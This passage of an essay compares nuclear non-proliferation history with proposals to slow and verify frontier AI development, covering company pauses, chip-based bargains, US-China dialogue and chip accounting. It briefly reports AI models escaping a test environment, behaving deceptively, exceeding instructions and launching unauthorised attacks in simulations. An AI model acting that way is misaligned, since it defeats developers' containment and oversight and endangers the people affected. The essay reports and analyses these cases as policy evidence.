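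A new government could do more than a new chief executive because its rules would apply to every company in the country. But it would have to pass laws and enforce them against businesses it does not own, which is harder than closing a state laboratory. Brazil's experience suggests that the law would matter as much as the leader, since the 1988 constitution's limits on nuclear activity outlasted Sarney's presidency. If an American president slowed AI through executive orders alone, the next president could cancel them.

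### What the delays of 2026 achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the second half of 2026, without any law that required them to.

In August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. By late September Astra was on the market as GPT-6 Astra.

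On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly in tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. According to Jackson, it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task.

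OpenAI had a good reason to keep the flawed model from the public, and deciding to do so the day before its annual event for software developers was a real sacrifice. But its research continued. The company said it would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #195*. It also continued to sell GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute had just found carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

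Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. A company willing to cancel one model may release the next, and competitors that are behind have a strong incentive to ignore similar problems. De Klerk also made his decision without outside approval, but he was the head of a government and had no competitor to worry about.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

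Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days. Both can be right, because six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead over its rivals, but Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

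The same group expects more from waiting periods, in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should begin with 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
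|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The longer wait would have this effect only if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The estimates come from the group's own forecasting model and are very uncertain. The group also wants a much longer pause than Amodei does, so it has a reason to regard his measures as too small. Still, the comparison suggests that a short rule applied to every new model can achieve more than a longer delay to one training run.

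Amodei believes that Anthropic can influence its competitors by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then often take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work but thinks that Anthropic, by staying near the front, also encourages others to build powerful AI faster. OpenAI's pauses do not show whether Anthropic's example works, because they came before Anthropic's delay and the August pause followed a security failure at OpenAI.

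Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, even a US law binding every American company could not provide enough time without Chinese cooperation.

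## AI research: guarantees, bargains and inspection between rivals

South Africa gave up its bombs without a security guarantee or a bargain, but no rival gained when its program ended. A government that slowed AI development would hand an advantage to any rival that carried on. It would want protection from that rival, or a promise that the rival would slow down too and a way to check that it had.

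### Protection from a rival's AI

Swedish officers gave up their plans for a bomb more easily because they believed the United States would protect Sweden. The equivalent for AI would be a leading power's promise to defend a country that holds back on AI, for example if a rival used AI to attack that country's banks and power grid.

Existing alliances could probably cover the worst attacks, whatever tools the attacker used. But governments also want AI for economic growth and scientific research, which a promise of protection cannot replace. AI Frontiers also argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A protector would have to keep improving its ally's defenses as attackers' models improved.

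The United States and China have no stronger state to protect them, so they can only deter each other. Hatz describes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. In their version, a country would hesitate to seek dominance through superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) because its rivals could attack the data centers it needed.

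Baum and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that threats of retaliation could protect essential AI infrastructure from attack and allow rival AI powers to coexist fairly peacefully. The two ideas are hard to combine, because a threat that kept data centers safe would also weaken sabotage as a deterrent. Another weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that each government would have to know how close the other was to superintelligence, and both would have to treat an attack on a data center as something less than the start of a war.

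### Chips in exchange for restraint

Another kind of guarantee would promise countries a share of AI's benefits if they accept limits. O'Keefe (2024) models *Chips for Peace* on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which offered to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form the core of a group open to most other states.

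Members of the agreement would regulate the most advanced AI systems in their own countries, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep nonmembers from undercutting the rules. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous abilities. An international organization would set safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organization's experts could carry out inspections, and members could also assess each other. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and AI software.

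The threat of losing access depends on who makes the chips. According to O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

The benefits could include cheap access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to lead the design of these benefits. He also sees a risk that a country could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

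A supplier could avoid this by keeping the models on its own computers and selling access, which it could cut off at any time. But that would make the promise worth less to the country relying on it. In 1978 the United States stopped supplying reactor fuel to South Africa and Argentina, and both had enrichment programs that gave them an alternative. A government that gave up its own AI development for access to American models would have to trust that a later president or Congress would not cut off that access.

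*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter condition, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified the country's regulation of frontier AI. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in one joint project. The joint project would restore some of the central control that made South Africa's program easy to stop, though several governments would have to agree to stopping the project.

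The United States has used access to chips mainly to favor friendly countries. The Biden administration wrote an export rule that divided the world into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Close allies would face almost no restrictions, most other countries would face some, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would be unable to buy the chips. By May 2025, shortly before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signaled that it would repeal the rule.

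Access to chips can still attract partners. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But neither country is a leading developer of frontier models, so their decisions are weak evidence of whether such access could persuade a serious competitor to stop.

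Chips for Peace has the least to offer the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The United States already has the leading companies and chip designers, so access would be no reward. China wants better chips, but it is also building its own chip industry, and each success weakens the threat of exclusion. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He also acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies do most of the development, because governments may be lenient with their national champions or build advanced AI themselves.

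Early nuclear diplomacy gives another reason for doubt. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a chip agreement run by the United States and its allies the same way.

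### Could the United States and China copy Argentina and Brazil?

A bargain between equals would avoid that objection, because both sides would accept the same limits. Argentina and Brazil reached one, but they started from a much easier position:

| | Argentina and Brazil in the 1980s | United States and China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Neither could enrich uranium on an industrial scale | Both have advanced AI companies competing with each other |
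| Trust | They had settled their main dispute in 1979 | They still disagree over trade, Taiwan and technology theft |
| Technical contact | Nuclear specialists had visited each other since the 1970s | Government talks on AI have only recently become regular |
| Outside pressure | Foreign suppliers withheld technology from both | No outside country has similar power over both |

The difference in stakes may be the hardest to overcome. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the main American negotiators on AI with China, warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). No Argentine or Brazilian leader is known to have said anything similar about the other country's enrichment plant.

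Trust between the United States and China is also low. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists disputes from around the time of Trump's visit to China in May. A White House memo accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces. Argentina and Brazil were suspicious of each other too, but Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its war with Britain.

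Being evenly matched helped Argentina and Brazil, because Brazilian officials found inspections easier to accept once their country could also enrich uranium. In AI, close competition may have the opposite effect. Stafford and colleagues found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous in a model of technology races that Hatz summarises. They also found that spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The South American case is compatible with the finding about close competitors, because Argentina and Brazil were not racing for a bomb when they became equals.

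The Cold War superpowers are a closer match for the United States and China, since they really were racing. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable situation would look like. The United States and China could perhaps start with their common interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, since neither would have to give up its own models to do so.

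### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China moved closer on AI in 2026. Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May produced new channels for consultation. The AI governance center at Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by the Stanford forum DigiChina, American and other specialists were less certain what the channels would achieve.

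Officials discussed AI again in September as part of trade talks. The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". When Xi visited the White House a few days later, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

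The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that the White House promised a meeting by November and said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

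An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, the US government could explain that it had not ordered the attack. But as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Each government would also decide what to disclose, so the channel could not show whether either was hiding something.

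In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such exchanges could create the kind of technical contact that came before inspections in South America. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him warning that the countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

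Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because it risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety methods could carry the same risk. A company that explains how it tests a model's hacking ability may also reveal what the model can do.

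Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The most specific result concerned weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a computer-generated list.

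So far the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has promised to limit its AI research or admit inspectors. This resembles the 1980 agreement under which Argentina and Brazil began exchanging nuclear information while both secretly worked on enrichment. They took another eleven years to create ABACC.

### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

An agreement to limit AI development would need inspectors and something for them to measure. Many researchers suggest compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Sastry and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Hatz discusses, argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. A data center big enough to train a leading model is also hard to hide, since one with 100,000 advanced chips would use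 roughly 100 megawatts of electricity or more.

Chip accounting could work much like the accounts for enriched uranium. Manufacturers would record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report its location and any later sale. Inspectors would visit data centers, check a random sample of serial numbers and compare the total with the manufacturers' records. They could use electricity bills to look for unreported chips, as the IAEA used electricity records to check production at South Africa's Y-Plant.

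The inspectors would then have to check what the chips had been doing. Companies could declare each large training run in advance and keep records of it. Inspectors could test those records by repeating a small part of the training to see whether it gave the same result.

A rough calculation shows why counting chips could be useful. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. The whole run then takes:

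100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds = about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations

If the company hid 1% of its chips from inspectors, those 1,000 chips would need almost 25 years to repeat the run. A small error in the count would therefore not hide a project of the same size. At the Y-Plant, by contrast, measurement errors were large enough to hide the uranium for many bombs.

Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz also reviews, compared AI with nuclear arms control and was fairly optimistic. He argued that inspecting AI could become about as manageable as inspecting nuclear arms if governments concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and develop the methods early. O'Keefe writes that special features built into chips could confirm how a chip had been used while keeping some of the owner's secrets, or stop it from working outside an approved setting. He adds that nobody knows how well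 these features would withstand a determined government.

Another article from AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China do not need to wait for such technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors who can interview staff and read internal records may find things that counting chips would not reveal.

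But full access would also expose valuable secrets. Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges, and it trusted ABACC partly because its inspectors came only from Argentina and Brazil. This would not work for the United States and China, since each most wants to keep its secrets from the other. They might accept inspectors from other countries, or equipment that reports only whether a company has kept to an agreed limit, though both sides would have to trust the equipment.

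### Where chips differ from uranium

Inspectors can learn more from uranium than from chips. They can measure uranium's enrichment and tell reactor fuel from material for a bomb. Chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and the same chip can be used to design a medicine or a cyberattack. O'Keefe compares AI chips with highly enriched uranium but acknowledges that the chips have many more harmless uses.

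Training a model also leaves less physical evidence than enriching uranium does. Inspectors could measure the Y-Plant's 371 metric tons of waste, at least roughly, years after the plant closed. When a training run ends, the chips are unchanged, and the operator can use them for something else. Unless inspectors were already watching, they would depend on records that the operator could have altered.

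The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, then after five years the 1,000 hidden chips in the example could train a model as capable as the original in about nine months instead of 25 years. To prevent this, inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips, soon including those at universities and ordinary businesses. The problem is less serious if the aim is only to slow the most advanced projects, since these would probably still need very large data centers. AI Frontiers questions even this, because chips may stop being the main limit on progress if larger training runs no longer bring large improvements.

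Chip inspections also matter mainly before a model is finished. If a developer releases the trained weights, people can run the model on much less hardware than the developer needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear history has no direct equivalent to such a release.

These problems make a general ban on dangerous AI very hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth, writing about military AI in 2022, recommend limiting only specific, well-defined abilities, and only when both sides want the limit and can check that it is being followed. Where checking is impossible, several researchers in Hatz's review suggest building confidence over time through informal rules and exchanges of information.

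### Is the nuclear comparison useful at all?

Hatz concluded from the 43 works she reviewed that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence. Governments can recall that they once seriously discussed ideas as ambitious as the Baruch Plan, and can learn to avoid repeating a failure. Hatz also considers it a lesson when a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

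Her selection method favors this conclusion. She included only works that tried to learn something about AI from the nuclear domain, and left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Most people who think the comparison is a waste of time would not have written a work that qualified. Her argument is also hard to disprove, because she counts both similarities and differences as useful.

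An AI Frontiers article argues that the nuclear comparison is harmful because it directs effort toward the wrong institutions. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. AI, it argues, is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and its software spreads easily. The article recommends learning from bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

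Those models suit many everyday uses of AI, such as medical devices or bank loans, but are less suited to a contest between rival powers. Countries cooperate on aviation safety because they all want planes to land safely, while a government that expects to win an AI race may not want common limits. AI Frontiers also accepts that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, although it regards the idea as unproven. If it did, AI would become more like nuclear weapons in the way that matters most to rival governments.

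In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology and often disagreed about where it lay. She is responding to critics, who often say that nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind and AI has none. Governments adopted the controls that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable ones.

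The history of Argentina and Brazil supports her point. They long insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, then agreed in 1991 to treat them like weapons. The two governments had moved the line between permitted and prohibited uses, even though the technology had not changed. Governments could draw a line for AI too, for instance by requiring inspection of training runs above a certain size. They would have to choose a threshold that inspectors could measure, and move it as the technology changed.
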